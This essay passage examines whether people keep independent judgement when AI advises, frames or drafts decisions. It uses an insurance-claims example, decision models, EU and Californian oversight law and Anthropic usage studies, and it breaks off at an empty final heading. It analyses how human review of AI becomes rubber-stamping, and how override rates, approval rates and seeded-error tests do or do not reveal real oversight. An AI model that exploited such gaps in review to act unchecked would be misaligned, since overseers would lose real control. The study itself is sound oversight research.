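Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than the participants in most of these experiments. They take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. The county gave them a predictive model that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault fed the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

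Staff had changed their decisions when the model was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they could not have been watching for it. By the counterfactual test, their judgement was independent, because their decisions followed the evidence even when the scores did not.

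Several things may explain the contrast with the experiments. Staff had the caller's account and could look at the family's records, whereas participants in the puzzle experiments had only the puzzle and the chatbot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. Staff also had experience making these decisions without a score, and each decision concerned a real child.

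The form of the advice also differed. A bare number comes without reasons, so staff have to supply their own, whereas a language model's answer comes with supporting arguments. Sánchez finds it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies in that review tested this directly.

The hotline evidence is limited because nobody assigned the wrong scores at random, and rejecting a wrong score does not guarantee the right decision for the child. But unlike the puzzles, it concerns real decisions by experienced staff, and it makes it hard to claim that people in general cannot catch an AI's mistakes. A claims handler who reads the file herself is in much the same position as the hotline staff, while one who reads only the AI's summary is closer to someone with a puzzle and a chatbot.

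### What workers report about their own thinking

Experiments rarely show how people use AI in their own jobs. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI at work. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the survey, the more confidence workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported.

The survey cannot show that confidence in AI made workers think less, because they may trust the AI most with routine tasks, such as rewording an email, that never needed much thought. Thinking less is also not always a fault, since checking every line from a reliable tool wastes time. Judging whether it was a fault here, or calculating either of the two reliance rates, would require knowing how often the AI was right on those 936 occasions.

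People also misjudge how AI affects their work. In a trial with 16 experienced software developers, which Margondai and colleagues also cite, AI tools from early 2025 made the developers 19 per cent slower, but the developers believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments could not tell how strongly an AI had influenced them. A worker who completely surrenders her judgement to AI might still report a lot of critical thinking, because she read the answer attentively and found nothing wrong with it.

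Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that reports of reduced effort describe workers' experience but do not show that they have lost skill. The survey is best read as evidence that many workers notice a change in how they think when they trust the tool, which is a reason to measure their decisions directly.

### Whether deferring to a better system is a failure of judgement

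In the table, a handler who always follows the AI gets 85 claims right, and one who decides case by case whether to follow it gets 84. One may fairly ask what the tenants gain from the second handler's independence.

One answer is that deferring can be an exercise of judgement. The handler already defers to surveyors and plumbers, and it takes judgement to know whose word to accept. She is right in only 10 of her 35 disagreements with the AI. If she can't tell which 10, she does best to follow it every time, and insisting on her own view would cost tenants money. The argument gets stronger as the AI improves. Suppose a new version also gets right 8 of the 10 claims that only she used to get right, raising its score to 93. If she still rejects a fifth of its right answers when they disagree, she will score at most 90, even if she catches its errors on the other two claims.

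The opposing view is that handlers should decide each claim on its own evidence. The AI's 85 per cent accuracy is an average over many files, and a tenant whose photographs plainly contradict the recommendation is owed a decision based on those photographs. A handler who always defers also adds nothing, because the insurer would get the same 85 claims in every 100 right without her, yet her name on the letter suggests that a person assessed the claim. If all forty handlers defer, they all repeat the AI's mistakes on the same kinds of tenant. If they judged the claims themselves, they would at least make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague might notice some of them.

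Both answers have merit, and the counterfactual test helps to decide between them if we ask whether the handler would stop deferring to the AI if it became less reliable. Dratsch's radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reasonable grounds for trust at the outset. Shaw and Nave's participants had less reason for their trust. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose. Even those who learned the result after every puzzle still followed most of the wrong answers, so their deference depended only partly on the chatbot's reliability.

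Deferring to the AI is sound judgement when a claims handler knows how it has performed on similar claims and would change her practice if its performance got worse. Few handlers are in that position, because they seldom hear which refusals were mistakes. A handler who defers because of good records of the AI's performance has judged the system competently but has not judged the claim itself, so an insurer that wants a second opinion on the claim must get it another way.

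## When AI frames the problem

Framing means setting the question, the options and the criteria before anyone chooses. In the burst-pipe claim, the label "gradual leak" and the list of options are framing, while the recommendation to refuse the claim is advice. A handler who distrusts the software may reject that advice and pick half payment from the list instead. She has overruled the AI's recommendation but kept its list, which left out full payment. A study of reliance might count this as a success because she turned down wrong advice.

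Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, point out that most research assumes an AI makes a recommendation and the user accepts or ignores it. They instead treat anything an AI shows as a cue that can change how a person reasons. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority often begins before the final decision, when a system defines what the decision is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost or merit as a score.

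An insurer's claim form also frames a claim, but people at the insurer wrote it once and can all read it. An AI assistant writes a new framing for each file, and the claims handler may see that framing before she sees the facts.

### Two managers who make the same decision

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes between carrying out the steps of a piece of work and governing it. Governing means setting the goals and criteria, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgement. A person can hand most of the steps to AI and still govern, or do most of them herself while following the AI's criteria. Ru presents this as a proposal with testable predictions, but has no original data to support it.

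Suppose two managers at the insurer each have to choose a plumbing contractor from the same four firms, and both choose Firm A. The first remembers tenants whose kitchens flooded twice, so she decides to compare the firms on cost, speed and the share of repairs that fail within a year. She has an AI extract the figures from thousands of invoices and rank the firms. The second asks the AI what matters in a contractor. It suggests cost and speed, and he spends two days working through the invoices by hand.

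The counterfactual test shows how the two managers differ. If 20 per cent of Firm A's repairs had failed instead of 4 per cent, the first manager would have chosen another firm. The second would probably still have chosen Firm A, because failed repairs were not among his criteria. But if the AI had misread the invoices and reported Firm A's prices at half their true level, only the second manager would have had the right figures.

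The first manager decided what the choice should depend on, so she has the better claim to have kept her judgement. The second manager worked from the AI's list of criteria and kept his skill at analysis. This conclusion would change if he had questioned the list and could defend it, because professionals often take criteria from a textbook and make them their own. It would also change if she had copied her criteria from last year's tender without thinking.

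Her advantage may not last, either. She knows about repeated floods because she once handled such claims, but a manager who never reads the records has fewer chances to notice a missing criterion. In *Cognitio Emergens*, Lin (2025) describes a possible end point, "epistemic alienation", in which researchers lose interpretive control over knowledge they formally endorse, though this concept also has no data behind it.

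### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing with AI can change the opinions people report afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned people to write alone, with an assistant instructed to argue that it is good, or with one instructed to argue that it is bad. The assistants used GPT-3, an older language model, and suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused.

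People who used an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction (0.19 standard deviations, against 0.22 for the favourable one).

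Convenience only partly explains why participants leaned towards the assistant's side. On average, they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned that way. Only 10 per cent of people whose views matched the assistant's, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, found its suggestions unbalanced.

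Participants took the survey in the same session, so the experiment did not measure how long the shift lasted. Some may also have encountered a good argument for the first time, which is a legitimate reason to change their minds. An assistant that argues for one side also comes closer to giving advice than one that labels a file does.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at framing by reanalysing 1,291 of the earlier sessions to track which topics people wrote about. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in text they wrote themselves. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about it.

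Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. People with either assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

Bhat and colleagues also had 19 other people write with an opinionated assistant, and interviewed them while replaying their writing sessions. The writers felt in control because they could delete or edit anything, but they often reworded a suggestion and kept its idea. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions that criticised it because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected suggestions they disliked and then wrote rebuttals, so the assistant still determined their topic.

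The researchers made the assistants opinionated on purpose and caution that more neutral ones may have weaker effects. But an assistant without an obvious opinion can also change a writer's position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users of AI than among people without it. That comparison covers only about 70 people, a language model classified the essays, and heavy users may already have had weaker opinions.

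### Fewer ideas across a group

A frame that helps one person may harm a group if everyone gets the same one. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative than stories written without AI, but the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

A newer experiment with metaphors found much the same. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), 351 raters judged metaphors without knowing whether the writers had used AI. Help from AI raised the ratings. It also made the metaphors less diverse as a set, except when people writing in a second language used AI in their native language to refine their work. The loss of diversity therefore depends partly on how people use AI.

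*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that as more of a population adopted AI, average quality generally rose and diversity fell. Diversity fell most steeply when users copied one AI answer. It fell less when the human and the AI both contributed, but was still lower than without AI.

One likely cause is that a model's answers vary less than people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares responses to the same open-ended prompts in 13 languages. In 12 of them, answers from two different models were more alike than answers from two people. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. A handler who wants a second view will therefore get more variety from another vendor's model than from asking her own again, but she will probably get even more from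 a colleague.

Less variety may be acceptable if the ideas are good. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that product ideas from AI were seven times as likely as people's ideas to rank in the top tenth, as measured by customers' intention to buy. The AI's ideas were also more alike, which may matter less to a firm that needs one good idea than to one that needs twenty different ones. The study compared AI's ideas with people's, so it does not show what people produce with AI's help.

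Similar wording also doesn't necessarily mean similar thinking. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website, between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike in its literal syntax, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged. This is a useful check on the experiments because it covers years of work outside the laboratory. However, unlike handlers who share an assistant, Kaggle contestants have a strong reason to find an approach their rivals have missed.

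### A panel of five

A group can make worse decisions even when AI improves every member's judgement. Suppose five people vote on whether to pay disputed claims. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵).

Now suppose all five adopt the framing in one AI summary, and that framing is right 80 per cent of the time. All five reach the right verdict whenever the framing is right, and otherwise they are all wrong. Each member's accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points, but the panel's has fallen from 84 to 80 per cent.

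The result depends on how many members adopt the framing. The table assumes that the AI's errors are independent of those of members who do not use it.

| Members who adopt the AI's framing | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 84% |
| 1 | 72% | 86% |
| 2 | 74% | 85% |
| 3 | 76% | 80% |
| 4 | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% |

The five-member panel does best when one member adopts the AI's framing, because the panel gains a more accurate vote and keeps four independent ones. Once three members adopt the framing, they always vote together and the other two can't outvote them.

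Agreement also becomes less informative. Without AI, the five are unanimous on about 17 claims in 100 and right on nearly 99 per cent of those. With a shared framing, they are unanimous on every claim and right on 80 per cent. A chair who still treats a unanimous vote as almost certainly right will trust a wrong judgement on one claim in five.

The example overstates how well the panel would do without AI, because colleagues who trained at the same firm tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on some claims all five would reach the same judgement even without AI, and be right 70 per cent of the time. If this happened on more than about 27 claims in 100, the panel alone would be right less than 80 per cent of the time, and the AI's framing would improve its decisions. A shared framing that was right more than 84 per cent of the time would help even a fully independent panel. Whether an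 insurer should worry therefore depends on how often its staff already make the same mistakes, which few firms have measured.

### Managers' practical wisdom

Lindebaum, Balasubramanian and colleagues argue in the *Academy of Management Review* (2026) that relying too much on generative AI may erode managers' ability to see what a problem is about. They focus on "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers develop through first-hand experience, reflection and dealing with people. The University of Bath summarises the argument in *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). For example, a manager who asks AI to diagnose a difficult team's problems might ask her staff fewer questions and hear fewer points of view. She would then learn less from the experience and have less to draw on next time.

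They call this "epistemic de-skilling" and expect it mostly when managers are short of time and use AI as a shortcut. They also describe the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their own assumptions. They expect accountability to encourage up-skilling because, when the AI cannot explain its answer well, a manager who has to justify her decision must work out the missing reasons herself.

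The article is theoretical and does not show that managers have lost or gained practical wisdom. Its account of how managers learn fits the two managers above, since the first got her best criterion from claims she had handled. Its argument that using AI leaves managers with less experience is weaker. A manager who saves an hour on a report could spend it with her staff, much as the Middlebury students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading. Experience can also mislead. A manager who never learns which refused claims were valid may become more confident over twenty years without becoming wiser.

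### When AI widens the options

AI can also suggest possibilities that a person would have missed. Ru cites design experiments by Hou and colleagues (2025) in which generative AI improved designers' creative performance when they were generating ideas, apparently because they became less fixed on their first ones. In an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024), however, participants who saw AI-generated images had fewer and less varied ideas, and stayed close to the images.

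The broadest favourable evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which covered 30 kinds of decision. Its 1,500 participants learned about a decision problem, said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot and then made a final choice. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to the chatbot significantly moved people away from their leaning in 10 of the 30 tasks and further towards it in only one.

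Chance alone cannot easily explain the ten significant results. At the researchers' threshold (p < 0.10), about three tasks in 30 would show a significant effect in one direction or the other even if the chatbot had none. But participants who moved away from their first leaning did not necessarily choose better. Participants had also formed a leaning before the chatbot produced anything, whereas a handler who opens a file already labelled "gradual leak" has not yet formed one.

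AI can give each person more options while reducing the range a group considers. Suppose five managers each think of three ways to reduce a backlog of claims, and have ten different ideas between them. With an assistant, each considers five ideas, all from the same list of six. Each manager has more to choose from, but the group now has at most six ideas instead of ten. Ru predicts a similar effect within individuals, with AI opening new directions while crowding out ideas they had begun to develop. Nobody has yet shown both happening in the same person during the same task.

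### Recording the problem before and after

To measure framing, researchers need to record how a person states the problem before she sees the AI's version. Ru suggests collecting problem definitions, concept maps or early hypotheses both before and after. An insurer could give claims handlers the raw file and ask each to write down the question to settle, the options and the evidence that would decide between them. The handlers would then read the AI's summary and write all three again. People who don't know which version came first could compare the two and count what the handler added, kept and dropped.

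Handlers may change their minds just from rereading the file, so a control group should reread it without the AI's summary. Suppose 90 per cent of the control group keep the question "did the joint fail suddenly?", but only 70 per cent of those who see the summary do. The AI has then reduced the share of handlers who keep that question by 20 percentage points.

The insurer should also test different framings of the same file. Half the handlers would see "gradual leak" and the other half "burst pipe", with identical facts. Any systematic difference in their second statements would then come from the label. To interpret that difference, the researchers need to know how the software presents the choice. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026), written for education, recommends specifying in advance which decision is under study, who may choose, veto or override, and how the system arranges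 the options, including its defaults.

Writing a statement first may protect people from the AI's framing, because they tend to stick to what they have written. Jakesch and colleagues therefore did not ask for opinions before the writing task. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought beforehand, but the assistant had affected those answers too. An insurer could avoid this problem by adding two groups of handlers who write only one statement, one group after reading only the file and the other after reading it with the AI's summary. Comparing these groups would show how the AI's framing affects handlers who see it first, as they would at work.

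A changed statement may be an improvement, since the AI may have found the plumber's remark that the handler overlooked. Some of the files should therefore be closed claims where experienced assessors have agreed on the right question. The insurer can then count how often the AI's summary leads a handler to that question and how often it leads her away from it.

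## Formal authority, real authority and agency

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. A claims handler who signs a letter refusing a burst-pipe claim has formal authority over that decision, but she has no real authority if she would have signed whatever an AI assistant recommended.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses this distinction to explain why bosses so often approve what their subordinates propose. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice. But if she knows little about the options, she may replace a good proposal with a worse one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she does better to approve the proposal as long as the subordinate's aims are reasonably close to hers, which they call rubber-stamping. The subordinate then has real authority because he has the information.

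The model also predicts how much a boss will check. For a handler who reviews an AI's recommendations, the condition is (1 − *α*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), where *α* is the share of claims the AI gets right, *B* is the value of getting a claim right, *E* is the share of claims she investigates herself, and *g*′(*E*) is the effort of investigating one more. She stops when another check would take more effort than its likely gain is worth.

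Suppose the AI is right on 80 claims in 100, she finds it worthwhile to investigate 80 of the 100, and she always finds the right answer when she investigates. A new version is right on 95, which cuts the expected gain from a check to a quarter of what it was. If the effort of one more check rises in proportion to the number she does, she now investigates only 20. With the old version, she accepted 20 recommendations unchecked and 4 were wrong. With the new one, she accepts 80 unchecked and 4 are still wrong. The better AI saves her a lot of time but does not reduce the number of mistakes, and it now settles four times as many claims. Other numbers would give a different count of mistakes, but in this model a more accurate AI always means less checking. As the model predicts, Dell'Acqua's recruiters read résumés less carefully when they had the better AI.

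Too much work and too little time also shift real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a thesis if they become involved only after it is finished. A handler who first sees a claim after the AI has drafted the refusal is in a similar position. But a boss who knows little can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful options. The handler could likewise decline to sign any refusal until the file contains evidence that the leak was gradual.

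The theory needs two changes before it fits AI. First, human subordinates have interests of their own, such as a career or an easier job, whereas an AI's recommendations may depart from the handler's aims because a vendor or manager configured it to keep payouts down. That vendor or manager then holds some of the real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. Second, the theory's argument for light review does not apply to AI. Bosses have a reason to interfere less with human subordinates, who put more effort into proposals that are likely to survive, but software does not work harder when nobody overrules it.

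### Agency, autonomy and accountability

Three related terms are easy to confuse with agency, the capacity to set goals, choose for one's own reasons and change the outcome:

- Authority concerns who decides a particular matter. The tenant has no authority over the claim, but she exercises agency if she appeals and gets the refusal reversed.
- Autonomy is freedom to act without asking anyone. A handler who may settle claims under £500 alone has autonomy, but not much agency if a fixed formula dictates every settlement. Software can also run without asking anyone.
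- Accountability is the duty to answer for the result. A manager can be accountable for a claim she never saw.

Some researchers use these terms differently. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, use "system agency" for cases where an AI carries out most of a task autonomously and bears primary responsibility for it. In the terms used here, that is closer to autonomy combined with real authority. It cannot include accountability in the ordinary sense, because nobody can dismiss software or make it explain itself to a tribunal.

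### What a reviewer needs

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise it may become a ceremony. For the claims handler, this means having information, competence, time and the power to change the outcome. The importance of each becomes clear if she has the other three:

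- Without information, she sees only a summary that omits the plumber's remark about the joint. She is skilled and has the whole afternoon, and she still refuses a valid claim.
- Without competence, she has the complete file and plenty of time, but doesn't know what a long-standing leak looks like. The photographs tell her nothing.
- Without time, she has 60 files to sign in an eight-hour day, or 8 minutes for each. If a proper reading takes 25 minutes, she can read 19 and must sign the other 41 unread.
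- Without power, she sees that the refusal is wrong, but an agent has already sent the letter and she cannot reopen the claim.

She loses real authority over a claim if she loses any one of these. An insurer therefore achieves little by training its handlers to spot AI errors if they still have 8 minutes per file.

Power is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because a handler may have the right to override the software but be reluctant to use it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in experience and rank can keep junior crew from voicing concerns. Something similar could happen if managers treat the software as the expert and demand written reasons only from handlers who disagree with it. Herrmann's *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that management's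 rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. But an obstacle doesn't always remove the power. The Allegheny County hotline staff resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them.

A person has time to supervise only a limited number of AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* compares this limit to a manager's span of control and argues that organisations need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate.

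A reviewer may still sign without reading even when all four conditions are met. Similarly, the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model could inform herself but often decides it isn't worth the effort. The conditions make real authority possible, but Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards and feedback suggests that whether a reviewer exercises it depends partly on what she gains by doing so.

### Blame without control

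In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public accounts focused much more on the errors of the operators and pilots than on how automation had shaped their jobs.

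In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had inadequate safety procedures and supervised its drivers too little. Her job was to watch a system that rarely needed intervention, which, as Bainbridge noted, people cannot do effectively for long.

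The Tempe case also shows the limits of the crumple zone idea. The safety driver could have watched the road and braked, so she bore some of the responsibility. Calling every blamed operator a crumple zone would excuse people who had control and did not use it. It is fairer to judge a claims handler who signed a wrongful refusal by which of the four conditions she had. She deserves criticism if she had the whole file, the training, an hour to spare and the power to pay the claim, but most of the criticism belongs to whoever designed the job if she had only 8 minutes and a summary.

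### Two offices with the same override rate

Staff can override an AI equally often whether or not they review its recommendations, although managers often cite the override rate as evidence of review. Suppose an insurer's offices in Leeds and Bristol each receive 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse a claim, of which 20 are wrong. Each office overrides 20, or 2 per cent. The Leeds reviewers read every file and override exactly the 20 wrong recommendations, while the Bristol reviewers read nothing and override 20 at random to look busy.

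| | Leeds | Bristol | No reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 20 | 0.4 on average | 0 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 0 | 19.6 on average | 0 |
| Wrong decisions sent to customers | 0 | 39.2 on average | 20 |

Bristol's reviewers nearly double the number of wrong decisions, yet a manager who looks only at the override rate would think the two offices were equally good. Reviewers in both offices have the same formal authority, and their overrides change outcomes. But Bristol's decisions do not depend on the facts of the claims, so its reviewers fail the counterfactual test for independent judgement.

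The insurer can quickly reveal the difference by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the AI's output. If it plants ten in each office, Leeds will catch all ten, while Bristol has an 82 per cent chance of catching none and less than a 2 per cent chance of catching two or more. Real offices will fall between these extremes, so it takes more than ten seeded errors to tell a fairly good office from a mediocre one.

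The override rate is still somewhat useful if the insurer knows how often the AI is wrong. An office that overrides 2 per cent of recommendations when 5 per cent are wrong misses at least three fifths of the errors. The insurer can therefore treat a low rate as a warning when the AI is poor, but can learn almost nothing from it when the AI is good.

Seeded errors show only whether reviewers notice the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. If the insurer removes the planted errors before any letter goes out, a good result does not show that a reviewer could have stopped a real payment.

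### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

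Article 14 covers the information reviewers receive and their power to override the system. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have.

These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The high-risk list includes AI used to price life and health insurance but not AI used to handle household claims, so the burst pipe claim would fall outside it.

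An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), could still cover the tenant. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

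A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If an insurer refuses almost every claim to which a vendor gives a high fraud score, the same reasoning could apply to the vendor, even though a handler signs each refusal.

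California adopted a similar idea for employment. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 30 September 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on its output, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. Without that corroboration, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employee must also receive written notice. In 2025, the governor had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion.

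National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds from the file that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the flag as a reason to dismiss her. This duty is stricter than a right to override, because the reviewer cannot corroborate the flag without reading the file.

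Both the SCHUFA judgment and the Californian law consider who has real authority over a decision, not just who signs it, but their phrases "draws strongly" and "primarily relies" are vague. The Californian law does not define its phrase, and an employer could claim that the software was only one factor among several. One way to test that claim is to give managers prepared files in which the software's output is wrong and count how often they follow it.

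### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people do badly. In Green's view, these policies can also do harm, because they give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, on the grounds that a person will catch the errors, and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show, before adopting it, that the proposed oversight works.

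Much of the evidence on over-reliance supports Green, and telling people about automation bias seems a weak remedy. Even the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had trained in evaluating AI output, did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism of Article 14, arguing that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little to address how design and context cause the bias. That context includes the reviewer's daily caseload, which the employer sets and a vendor's on-screen warning does not change.

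Defenders of oversight rules reply that people do not always fail, as the Allegheny County staff showed. When people do fail in experiments, it may be because they lack something they need, such as independent information, which better-designed jobs could supply. Human reviewers also do more than detect errors. A tenant who appeals can tell a reviewer about facts that were never in the file, and would lose that chance if the insurer removed reviewers because they miss mistakes.

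The last reply justifies keeping someone to hear appeals, but not requiring a signature on every routine decision. The other replies depend on whether a particular workplace provides the conditions, which Green wants agencies to demonstrate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. Leeds and Bristol could both pass a checklist for whether a trained person reviews each recommendation and can override it. Green's objection is strong against rules that require only such a checklist, and much weaker against rules that require evidence such as the results of tests with seeded errors.

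### Handing decisions to Claude

Evidence on whether people give up control in everyday use of AI is scarce. In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and academic institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person "disempowered" in a situation if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

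Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds, in which users hand over moral judgements or delegate decisions that depend on their values, were rarer, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

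The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since people who regret what they did may never return to tell the chatbot.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values. People may therefore like handing over a decision until they see the result, so their immediate approval may be a poor guide to whether delegating was good for them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why,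 but it may reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

The study has limited relevance to work. It covers consumer chats with one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person delegates more over time. Claude itself classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this treats "moderate" and "severe" ratings as agreeing. The low figure for software is also partly due to the definition of disempowerment, which excludes delegating a purely technical task, so a developer who accepted every line of code unread might not be counted.

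The definition is awkward to apply to a job. A claims handler is supposed to follow her employer's policy, including the parts she dislikes, so her decisions can conflict with her values even when AI has no influence on them. For her, it matters more whether she could notice and change a decision that was wrong by her employer's own standards.

### Approving the actions of coding agents

Software developers who use coding agents can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) reported that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that when Claude Code did ask for permission, users approved 93 per cent of requests.

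These figures suggest that many developers have stopped reviewing individual actions, but they may still be supervising. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The 93 per cent approval rate is no more informative than the offices' override rates, because approving that many requests would be sensible if nearly all of them were sound.

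Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can stop or reverse the action afterwards at some loss to herself. She will therefore tolerate any mistake that hurts her less than reversing it would. This can work well for code, because a developer can often undo a change in seconds. It suits the insurer's agent much less, because the insurer cannot unsend a refusal and may struggle to recover a payment. Habits that are reasonable in software development may therefore be risky in a claims department.

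### Does willing delegation reduce agency?

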